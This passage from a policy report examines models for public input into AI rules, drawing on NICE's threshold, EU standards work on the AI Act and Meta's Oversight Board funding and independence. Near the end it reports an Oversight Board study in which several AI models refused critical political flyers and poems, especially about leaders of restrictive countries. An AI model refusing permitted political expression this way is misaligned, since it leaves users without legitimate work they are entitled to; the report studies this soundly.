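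Fifteen patient organisations praised the decision to consult a carer on both the scope and the draft, in the European Patients' Forum's *Patient organisations’ joint statement on the first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) report*. They objected that one person could not speak for a whole community and that the consultation had started too late to shape the first version of the scope. According to the JCA report, assessors "considered" the carer's input, but the report gave little information about what changed as a result. The organisations also noted that there was little evidence on quality of life and the burden of treatment, and asked for a plain-language summary in every official EU language.

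Some of these complaints would be easy to resolve. A table with each comment, the assessors' response and any resulting change would add a page or two to the report. Wider representation is harder to achieve, because the assessors have to exclude people with conflicts of interest, and few people affected by a rare disease may be able to read a technical draft in time.

The carer's role also differed from that of NICE's Citizens Council. Carers know what a disease and its treatment are like, so they can say which outcomes an assessment should measure. Citizens chosen as a cross-section of the population can say how a health service should divide money among people with different diseases. Neither group can replace the other, and an AI developer similarly needs blind users to explain the difficulty a confirmation screen causes them and a wider public to judge how much protection from fraud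 would justify that difficulty.

Before the system began to produce reports, there were also fears that it could delay advanced therapies, which a group of patients, clinicians and companies set out in SMA Europe's *JCA should not hamper access to transformative ATMPs*. The first completed national assessment to use a joint report suggests otherwise. According to NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment*, Ireland's assessment body used the report on Itvisma, a gene therapy, in a rapid review that it finished before the Commission had published the report. This is one case, and the Irish assessors credited the company's prompt application. Other countries are still adapting. *National Implementation of the EU HTA Regulation* reports that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have revised what they ask companies to submit, to avoid collecting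 the same clinical evidence twice.

### Who controls the threshold

NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold stayed at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for over twenty years. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, argued for an increase. NICE announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 on 1 December 2025, as the United Kingdom reached a trade deal with the United States. The NHS in England could spend 25 per cent more on new medicines as a result, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*.

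In April 2026, NICE began applying the new range to both new appraisals and those already under way. The hypothetical drug at £32,000 per QALY would have been above the range in March and within it in April, with no new evidence.

NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year. It was already evaluating roughly 70 a year and recommending 91 per cent of them, so it was turning down only six or seven, and the change could reverse a large share of those refusals.

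The money may also come out of other patients' care. Suppose the NHS could gain one QALY for every £16,000 it spent on hiring more nurses. The £48,000 it spends on the example drug buys 1.5 QALYs, but would have bought three if spent on nurses. The patients who miss out on nursing will probably never know why, although those who get the drug know they have benefited.

A critic writing as occamresearch objects in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* that the government changed the threshold to settle a trade negotiation, without a review of what the NHS would have to give up. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, defended the government's role, saying that in a tax-funded service "it is right that the government decides on the level of health spend" (Building Better Healthcare, *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs*, 2025).

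Roberts has a good argument about the total budget, since voters can remove a government that taxes or spends too much. The argument is less convincing for the threshold, which also affects how the NHS divides its budget between new medicines and everything else. Unless the government adds enough money to pay for the extra medicines, other patients will lose out and a trade agreement will have changed the health service's priorities. The health department's consultation paper described the aim as consistent access to medicines, in a way "aligned to the government’s wider policy agenda".

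The public's values shaped how committees used the threshold, including how they treated age and when they had to explain an exception. But the government could change the number itself, which affects every appraisal. A shared AI body could divide power in the same way. Suppose its panel decides that agents must ask before any payment above $50, and six developers adopt the limit. Payment companies would have a strong reason to lobby for $200, and whoever could amend the figure between panels would have more influence than the panel. The body's rules could require a public explanation and a new panel before anyone changes a number that the public has set.

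Central control had some advantages here. The change was public, the government consulted on the regulations that made it possible, and critics knew who was responsible. If six companies had quietly raised their own limits, outsiders might have taken months to notice.

### Values or inconsistency

Two countries may reach different verdicts on the same drug because one values the benefit more highly, because they negotiated different prices, or because they compared the drug with different existing treatments. One committee may also have made a mistake. The European Union acknowledges that parallel assessments can produce different outcomes, and attributes the differences to each country's healthcare context. That explanation is convenient for national authorities because it treats every difference as justified.

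Decision rules account for some differences. When Culyer wrote in 2009, Ontario's drug committee applied a limit of 50,000 Canadian dollars per QALY rather strictly. NICE uses a range and allows many exceptions, and it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. According to *NICE’s new methods*, NICE's committees had long been willing to exceed the usual range for the sake of fairness. An expensive drug for a rare disease could therefore be rejected in Ontario and accepted by NICE, even if both committees agreed on every fact. A strict rule makes decisions easier to predict and inconsistencies easier to spot, but leaves less room for unforeseen cases.

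To find out how much is inconsistency, researchers need to know how often two committees in the *same* country would disagree. Suppose each committee departs at random from its country's usual standard on one drug in ten. Two committees with identical standards would then disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent of drugs. If committees in two different countries disagree on 30 per cent, the share of drugs on which the countries' standards really differ is

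(0.30 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.18)

or about 19 per cent. Roughly half of the disagreements would be noise. Even the other half would include differences in price and existing treatment as well as values.

The same calculation applies when an Indian panel and an American panel disagree about AI agents. A second panel in either country would help supply the missing figure.

The EU system should make national verdicts easier to interpret. Countries will start from the same clinical report and say how they used it, so differences in clinical evidence will explain less of the disagreement between them. Researchers could then examine how much comes from prices, comparators and thresholds, and whether the rest follows any consistent principle.

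### What AI developers lack

HTA has an imperfect common measure in the QALY, and a few questions about AI could have something similar. Suppose that in tests, agents make nine wrong purchases in 10,000 when they never ask for approval and two when they always ask, and that each request takes the user eight seconds. Asking for approval then takes about 22 hours of users' time for every 10,000 purchases and prevents seven mistakes, or roughly three hours for each mistake prevented. That is worthwhile if the typical mistake is sending a month's rent to a stranger, but not if it is buying the wrong brand of soup.

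Six developers could pay for one such test and let separate panels judge the results for groceries, rent and medicine. This would copy the European split between shared evidence and local values. But most of a behaviour document concerns things with no such measure. For example, no unit compares an honest answer that upsets a user with a tactful one that leaves something out, so a panel on honesty has to judge cases directly.

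A medicine is also much more clearly defined than an AI model. It has a fixed composition, and assessors consider it for a specified group of patients. An AI model can write a poem, diagnose a rash and buy shoes in one conversation, and its developer may replace it within months. The tovorafenib report appeared seven weeks after the drug's approval, and a developer might have changed its model twice in that time. But a developer can rerun a set of test purchases on a new model in a day, while a new clinical trial takes years. An assessment of AI agents could therefore stay current if the organisers publish the tests and keep the public's judgement separate from any one version's score.

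The hardest part of this model to reproduce for AI is a dominant buyer. A drug company has to take NICE's principles seriously because a refusal costs it most of its sales to the NHS. No single buyer has that much power over a developer with a billion individual users. But public bodies buy AI systems, and a health service could refuse any note-taking tool or booking agent that didn't meet rules set by a citizens' panel. The rules would apply only to what the health service bought, but a developer that had already built a compliant version would find it cheaper to offer the same version to other customers.

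## What standards bodies show about who gets heard

Competing companies can end up following the same text even without a dominant buyer. Standards bodies write technical rules that thousands of firms adopt because customers expect it or because it brings legal benefits. Consumer groups, trade unions and charities are allowed to help draft these rules alongside companies, so their experience is good evidence of whether a right to take part is enough to be heard.

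### From proposal to published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. A new standard starts as a proposal, usually from one of these members. If enough members support it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and a committee revises it until there is consensus, which in standards work means that no important group still opposes it on a major point. The national bodies then comment on the full draft and vote, and ISO publishes the standard if enough of them approve.

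Experts in a working group represent themselves or their employers, but delegates to the committee represent their country. Each national body has a "mirror committee" of its own members, which decides the position that the country's delegates must put forward. A charity that wants to affect the vote therefore has to persuade its country's mirror committee first.

European standards go through a similar procedure at CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that bring the national bodies together. When a standard is meant to support a law, the European Commission adds a step at each end, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first requests the standard. CEN and CENELEC draft it, hold a public enquiry and vote. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a "harmonised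 standard". From then on, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies may comply in some other way, but then they have to show that their method is good enough.

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI standards since 2021. It has to answer questions of value on behalf of a whole industry, as a shared public input body would. However, it isn't writing any developer's behaviour document, and the Act leaves general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to a separate code of practice.

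### Where value judgements enter

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how much bias a system may have.

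A recruitment tool might wrongly reject 4 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women. Judged by pass rates, it treats them almost equally, because 96 per cent of the men and 94 per cent of the women get through. But a qualified woman is one and a half times as likely as a qualified man to be rejected. Both comparisons come from the same data, so a standards committee has to choose which one counts and how large a gap to accept.

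A committee can avoid the question by requiring each company to choose a measure, set its own limit and keep records. Standards often prescribe a process like this instead of a result, which leaves the value judgement to the company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step for detecting bias and the harm might still remain.

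The Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts makes this harder. It requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but drafters must also avoid interpreting the law. Where the law's only standard is "acceptable", drafters have to interpret the law to write a test that gives every company the same answer.

Definitions can contain value judgements too. American technology companies pressed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act. In that standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its ISO/IEC counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it at the international level. The Commission eventually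 ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they were involved, or whose colleagues said so. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

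The Commission later cited a very different result, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The answers indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But two months before the questionnaire, in written answers to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) had accepted that industry was still in the majority.

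Much of the gap may come from how consultants were classified in each count. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the corporate share of the campaigners' list would have been 38 per cent rather than 55. Neither count is complete. The committee has more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search found at most about 70 per cent of them. The Commission doesn't report how many people answered the questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

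Even Commission officials cannot tell who employs each expert on the committee, because the membership list they can open names only the national body that appointed the expert. A shared body for AI developers could easily avoid this problem by publishing the employer and funders of everyone who writes its questions or briefings.

### Six ways to shut people out

Standards bodies can exclude people without turning anyone away. The evidence from JTC 21 is mostly interviews by Corporate Europe Observatory, some of them anonymous, but the committee's chair confirmed several of the main points on the record.

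Membership fees are the most obvious barrier. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that people pay to join a national body and can then ask to be part of its delegation. The fees deter small charities, but a multinational can pay to join in each country where it has an office and so gain several voices.

Unpaid time probably matters more. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and at best their employers cover their salaries. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that gathering comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A committee's membership can therefore look much more balanced than the group that drafts its standards.

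Newcomers also need to learn the procedures and vocabulary. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents, while some colleagues had worked on standards for twenty years. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and only requirements help to give companies the presumption of compliance. A campaigner who lets "should" replace "shall" may therefore lose the safeguard.

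That distinction is harder to notice in a second language, and experts usually negotiate in English. The evidence is thinner on this point, since neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission estimates how many people the use of English excludes. Translation helps at some stages. For example, DIN (2026) offered the draft standard on quality management in German and English. But a translated draft is little help in following a live argument about a verb.

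National bodies act as gatekeepers because they hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of France's mirror committee on AI, while civil society made up 4 per cent. Britain's committee had two civil society members out of 89, and 30 of the 52 people on the Dutch committee came from industry. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, where they had to present their country's agreed position but could choose how forcefully to do so.

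The agenda may also be set before outsiders arrive. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of these editors worked for companies. European consumer groups and unions have no automatic right to join the international committees, and Dornier said that attending them would double the resources these groups needed. They can object later in Europe, but by then a company's preferred wording is the starting point, and they need time and votes to remove it.

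### Delay and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The newsletter adamleonsmith also attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, a lack of resources and the effort of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. If that is right, some of the delay came from letting more people take part.

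The attempt to catch up made the drafting less open. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The group would consist of experts who were "already active", and these are the people with the time and money to attend regularly. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

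The EU then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The "Digital Omnibus", European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), was to make sure that companies had standards to follow before the duties began. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, also gave the state of each draft on 10 July. The table includes later developments for the quality management standard.

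| Subject of the standard | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Available since July 2026; harmonised since 14 October |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, taxonomy | Public consultations due to close between 16 July and 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation over; committee working through the comments in July |
| Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; public consultation due in September |

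CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the quality management standard the first in support of the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives an October date for the standard, 41 months after the European Commission's original request. The Commission made that request before OpenAI published its first Model Spec.

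The committee first finished a standard on how companies organise their work. The standard on bias, which requires some of the committee's most contestable value judgements, was among the last to reach the public. Several standards might not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission has been preparing guidance in case they are late. If it has to use that guidance, its officials will answer some of the questions that the committee could not settle in time.

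### How well the remedies have worked

#### Funded seats

European law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in standards work. One organisation represents each group, with EU funding but no vote. The Commission's grants average €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover every subject the organisations work on, from toys to machinery, so only a fraction is spent on AI.

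The funding has allowed some of these organisations to lead parts of the work as well as attend. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. The organisations do not all participate equally, even though they have an equal right to a seat. ECOS mostly monitors the work without joining the technical discussions.

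The Commission says EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but concedes that they still struggle with the length of the process, the way standards bodies govern themselves, a shortage of skills, and fragmented participation in national bodies. More money could help with skills and time, but it wouldn't give them a vote, and it would do little for organisations outside the four categories. A disability charity, for example, would have to cover its own costs or hope that one of the four took up its concerns.

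#### Balanced groups

ISO tried a more ambitious remedy for ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. The working group had six categories of expert: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and research, support services and others. Each national body could nominate one expert from each category. This made it much harder for a country to send only company staff, and it gave unions and consumer groups colleagues from other countries to coordinate with.

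The six groups that drafted ISO 26000 had balanced seats but not equal money or experience, and the national bodies still held the final vote. One group was a mixed category that could also include consultants with clients in industry. The standard took about five years and contains only guidance, so companies cannot be certified for following it. This was settled in the proposal that launched the project, before the balanced group met, so the experts could discuss what responsible companies should do but not whether the standard should bind them.

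They may also have found it easier to agree because so little was at stake legally. A balanced group writing harmonised standards would face stronger pressure, since each requirement could cost companies money. The AI Act's Advisory Forum is a milder version of such a group, since it gives advice and does not write standards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Forum's members elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI company.

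#### Free access to texts

Standards bodies sell the texts they write, and DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft on quality management. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling helps people check whether a company has followed a standard, but it is much less help to those who want to change one, because the Commission holds that the right of access begins only after the Official Journal cites the standard.

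Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and some national bodies let people read drafts for free at that stage. Earlier discussions are closed. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to bring more people into the work, says that current projects are confidential and refers readers to their national bodies for details.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to have consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected using its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules for the committee, because they would bar people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge.

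The second point is reasonable, but a committee that needs Microsoft's engineers can still disclose who they are. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. After 16 months, the campaigners had some support for their argument but no right to see the membership list.

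### The case for standards bodies

Despite these faults, standards bodies have solved problems that the AI developers' panels have barely begun to address. Thousands of firms, large and small, use their standards. A ten-person company that makes recruitment software can buy the same standard as Microsoft and get the same legal benefit. Several national bodies date from the early twentieth century, so companies can expect them to maintain and revise a standard long after its original drafters have retired. Standards bodies also give rivals an established place to agree technical rules, though competition law limits what they may agree.

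People who disagree with a standard can also challenge it. National members can appeal against decisions they think broke the rules. EU governments and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard after the Official Journal has cited it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Users have no comparable way to challenge a rule in a developer's behaviour document.

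The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 counts partly in the system's favour. Large companies wanted the international text, other experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies therefore did not simply get their way on the first standard to take effect under the AI Act. But European law supported the objectors, because the Act defines risk as risk to people. Outsiders would have a much weaker position if they opposed a company's wording on a question the law leaves open, such as how much bias is acceptable.

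### What a lottery would and wouldn't fix

A public input body that chose its members by lottery and paid them would remove several of the barriers. Members would pay no fee, no national committee could decide whom to send, and a company could not gain influence by sending more staff. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees among its 143 names. If a company employed one adult in 10,000, twenty randomly chosen panels of 500 people would include, on average, one of its employees in total.

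Choosing panel members by lottery would not change the agenda they are given. If a briefing defined risk as risk to the company, 500 ordinary people could deliberate without noticing that another definition was possible. They might be less likely to notice than campaigners, who have been suspicious for years. Specialists caught the problem in ISO/IEC 42001. A body for AI developers therefore needs consumer groups, unions and disability organisations to help write the remit and the briefing, even if they have no seats on the panel.

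Technical vocabulary would cause less trouble during the discussion, because organisers could explain the choice in ordinary words. The trouble would return when specialists turned the panel's answer into a rule. A panel might decide that an agent must ask before it pays a new merchant, and a drafter might weaken this to say that it "should" ask where practicable. Some panel members would have to check the draft, a step that OpenAI's study left out. Working in several languages creates a similar problem, since groups can deliberate in Hindi or Spanish but someone still has to combine their conclusions in one text.

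Unlike a lottery, standards bodies also let affected groups come forward themselves. An association of blind people that hears about a draft on payment screens can send comments or apply to join the work, whereas a random sample may include no blind people. A body that uses a lottery should keep something like the public enquiry, with a written reply to each comment, so that people it did not select can point out what the panel missed.

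The two approaches could work in sequence. For the recruitment tool, a panel would first decide whether to compare the people who get through or the people it wrongly rejects, and how large a gap is tolerable. A committee of engineers would then write a test that any company could run, and the public enquiry would follow. The panel has to meet before the drafting starts. JTC 21's draft on bias was due for public comment more than three years after the Commission first asked for AI standards. A panel that saw the question only then would be arguing over wording that specialists had already negotiated.

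## Funding, independence and competition law

Kettemann and Fertmann (2021), in *Platform-Proofing Democracy*, ask whether a social media council should serve one company or a whole industry. They use the term for an outside body that writes, applies or monitors a platform's rules about what people may post. A council for one company is easier to start because only that company has to agree. An industry-wide council has to deal with different rules on many platforms, but is more independent because it doesn't need any one company's support to survive. They suggest that a council could start with one or two companies and grow to cover the industry.

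A developer panel could grow into a standing body in the same way. Meta's Oversight Board has tried to do this for several years, and its experience shows where this approach can fail.

### What the Oversight Board does

Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan for Meta's Oversight Board in 2018. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, trace the plan to a privacy scandal at Facebook and claims that the company's carelessness had contributed to massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up against the company's own rules and international human rights law, and its rulings bind Meta. It also recommends changes to Meta's general policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

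*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This figure counts a small partial change the same as a complete one. A company is also more likely to accept modest proposals than expensive ones, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much the Board has changed at Meta.

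The Board has improved many of Meta's procedures, and some of the changes clearly matter to users. Meta now tells people which rule they broke when it removes a post, according to the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* But the Board had no say beforehand in one of Meta's largest policy changes. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta didn't consult the Board before it ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules in 2025.

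The Oversight Board (2026) calls itself "an independent body of experts". Its 20 members include law professors and a former prime minister of Denmark, and they were not chosen by lottery to resemble Meta's users. The Board is a useful precedent for funding and independence, but not for how to gather public input on values. Human rights law also gives it an outside standard that a panel on AI agents would often lack. For example, no treaty specifies how large a payment must be before an agent has to ask for approval.

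### Money that Meta cannot take back

Facebook set up a $130 million trust to fund the Board from 2020 to 2026, and Meta has now paid more than $280 million in total. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't reclaim the money if it dislikes a decision. In 2024 the company promised at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

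In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's budget significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In May, the Board's co-chair announced extra money to secure its work through 2028 (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*). The announcement did not include the amount or any commitment for later years.

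An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but does not guarantee the next payment. A body with four years' money can therefore publish a hostile finding with less fear of its sponsor's reaction than one with six months' money. There is no sign that the Oversight Board has softened its judgements to protect its funding, and in April 2025 it sharply criticised Meta's new policies. But staff can know that their jobs depend on a sponsor even if it never threatens them.

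A better arrangement would require the sponsor to top up the trust each year so that it always holds at least three years' spending. The sponsor could still withdraw, but the body would have three years to find other funding.

### Why the Board has not grown

The Oversight Board's founders designed it so that other companies could join, and its members approached several, but none joined. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* acknowledges that no other platform has set up similar oversight either.

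In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino gives three reasons why other companies did not join the Board. They thought Meta controlled it and worried about confidential information. They expected Meta to get the credit for any success. They could also learn from the Board's published opinions without paying. Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside Facebook, adds that companies such as TikTok considered similar boards but did not feel the same need to repair their reputations.

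The Board has since sought to work with AI companies. Engadget reports that some of them privately signalled interest, and that the Board opened talks with Meta about the idea in the autumn of 2025. Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's governing documents, and by April 2026 it had not indicated whether it would. Yet in March, Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) had described the Board as increasingly well placed to be an "industry-wide resource".

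Meta had agreed to an earlier amendment that let the trust fund a separate body for content disputes in Europe. Work on AI is more awkward because Meta competes with the companies the Board wants to serve. Board members have also spent years learning how Meta's systems work, and Meta may not want them to advise its rivals.

A developer's own panel may fail to grow into a shared one because other companies do not want to join a body that a competitor created, or because the founder does not want to let them in. A developer that hopes to share its panel should therefore settle the terms of entry at the start. The founding documents could let any company join on published terms without the founder's consent, and require separate staff to handle each company's confidential information.

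### Testing AI models without permission

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published its first study of AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, without a client. Researchers gave ten models from six companies the same seven prompts about a range of governments and leaders. The prompts were requests for protest flyers, critical poems, opinions, and satire that referred to violence.

On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical flyers and poems about countries with permissive speech laws, and 34 per cent of those about countries with restrictive laws. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Some models declined to criticise named leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy, and then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump.

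The pattern is worrying, but the study used few prompts and could not establish the cause. The models may have learnt from censored text, or their developers may have trained them to avoid requests that could endanger a protester. When the researchers asked for opinions instead of flyers, they found no significant difference in refusal rates.

This shows that a shared body can examine a developer's products without the developer's consent. Meta's model was among the ten, and Meta had no role in the research. But outside tests show only how a model behaves. In *Working in Partnership*, the Oversight Board invites other companies to adopt its approach and says its usual work depends on data that only Meta can provide.

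Of the companies tested, only Meta has to answer the Board, and only on its own platforms. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board has no formal way to influence the companies' policies, and no company had publicly shown interest in working with it. On 1 October, the Board appealed directly to AI builders in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

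### Starting with the whole industry

The alternative is to build an industry-wide body from the start. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, proposed such a council for social media. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, endorsed the idea in 2018 and urged companies to make industry-wide accountability "a top priority". In 2021, Kettemann and Fertmann reported that ARTICLE 19 was helping to introduce a national council in Ireland. A national council can cover many platforms while dealing with one legal system and a public that shares much of its political context. Kettemann and Fertmann add that a global association could connect such councils and set common working methods, forming a federated network.

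A later project, Platform://Democracy, asked 35 researchers from six continents to study existing councils for media, television and AI. HIIG's *Democracy on the internet* (2023) reports that the researchers saw little sense in a separate council for every platform and every country. They preferred one overarching commission on human rights online, modelled on the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law.

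Yoshino agrees that a separate board for each company is not ideal, and thinks that many companies should fund any board founded today. But he would prefer several bodies to one with so much authority. His disagreement with the researchers is smaller than it looks, because the commission they proposed would supply expertise without controlling any platform. A single body that only advises does less harm than one that gives orders, although its errors can still spread to everyone who follows its advice.

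### Four ways to pay

A shared body could get its money from one developer, several developers, a levy on the industry or the state.

| Who pays | Who could switch it off | What protection helps |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | That developer, by not renewing | An irrevocable trust that always holds several years' spending |
| Several developers | Any that pays a large share, or all of them together | A cap on each share, and commitments that end in different years |
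| A levy on the industry | The legislature | A rate fixed in law, and a collector separate from the body |
| The state | Ministers or the legislature, at the next budget | A budget for several years, and appointments that ministers don't control |

Joint sponsorship, which the Industry-Wide Forum used, makes a sudden closure less likely. Suppose each sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year. A body with one sponsor has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of still being funded after five years. If six sponsors pay equal shares and decide independently, there is about an 81 per cent chance that at least three remain, enough to cover half the budget. Expected funding is the same in both cases.

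In practice, sponsors' decisions to leave would not be independent. AI companies might all cut costs in the same downturn, or one departure might make it easier for others to leave. If one company provides half the funding, losing it does as much damage as losing three of six equal sponsors.

A permanent endowment would remove most of this risk. Suppose a shared body spends $1.5 million a year on a 3,000-person exercise and another $1.5 million on staff and offices. If investments earn 4 per cent a year after inflation, an endowment of $75 million would cover its costs indefinitely. That is about a quarter of what Meta has given the Oversight Board. However, a body that never needs new money has less reason to stay useful, so outsiders should be able to review its work and replace its leaders.

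In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board argues for wider funding. Companies whose products impose costs on society would pay into a public interest fund, similar to the universal service funds that extended internet access. If the law made payment compulsory, a company could not withdraw its money because it disliked a finding, and companies that now read the results for free would contribute. The levy could be tiny even if small developers were exempt. If large developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.003 per cent would raise the whole $3 million.

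But a levy needs a law, and companies could lobby to lower the rate or narrow the body's remit. A national levy would also leave the body answerable to one country's politicians, even if its findings affected users everywhere.

State funding has the same problem more directly. NICE's Citizens Council, described earlier, stopped meeting when NICE, the public body that ran it, stopped calling meetings. A government that buys AI for policing or war would also have an interest in what the public hears about those uses. State funding is therefore better suited to questions about private products than to questions about the state's own conduct.

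A company can control a body through appointments as well as money. Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, although the Board now recruits its own. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for good cause. The members of a panel chosen by lottery change anyway, so this protection matters most for the director and the staff who write the questions and briefings.

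### The duty to respond publicly

Meta's duty to respond is the easiest part of the Board's design for AI developers to copy. Meta must answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline, and had answered 326 by the end of 2025. A committee of the Board then tracks what Meta does and publishes its own assessment, so the company is not the only judge of its progress.

Suppose a panel recommends that agents ask the user before making a first payment to an unfamiliar merchant. A useful reply would state whether the developer accepts the rule, quote the new clause in its behaviour document and give a date for the change. If the developer limits the rule to payments above $20, it should explain why. A statement that the developer welcomes the recommendation and already takes security seriously would not count as a reply.

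The Board's founding member would also tell the people who contributed to a recommendation whether the company carried it out and, if not, where it stalled. Kettemann and Fertmann want researchers to have enough data to check the company's account. To check a promised change to an AI agent, for example, an evaluator could run test purchases before and after the date it was due.

On the Democracy Levels scale, a body to which the developer only has to respond stays at L1, because the developer still makes the decision. Such a body can still have a large effect. Yoshino insisted on binding powers before joining the Board, but now thinks its recommendations have changed Meta more than its binding decisions. Many of those decisions only corrected obvious errors, while the recommendations dealt with the training and policies behind the errors.

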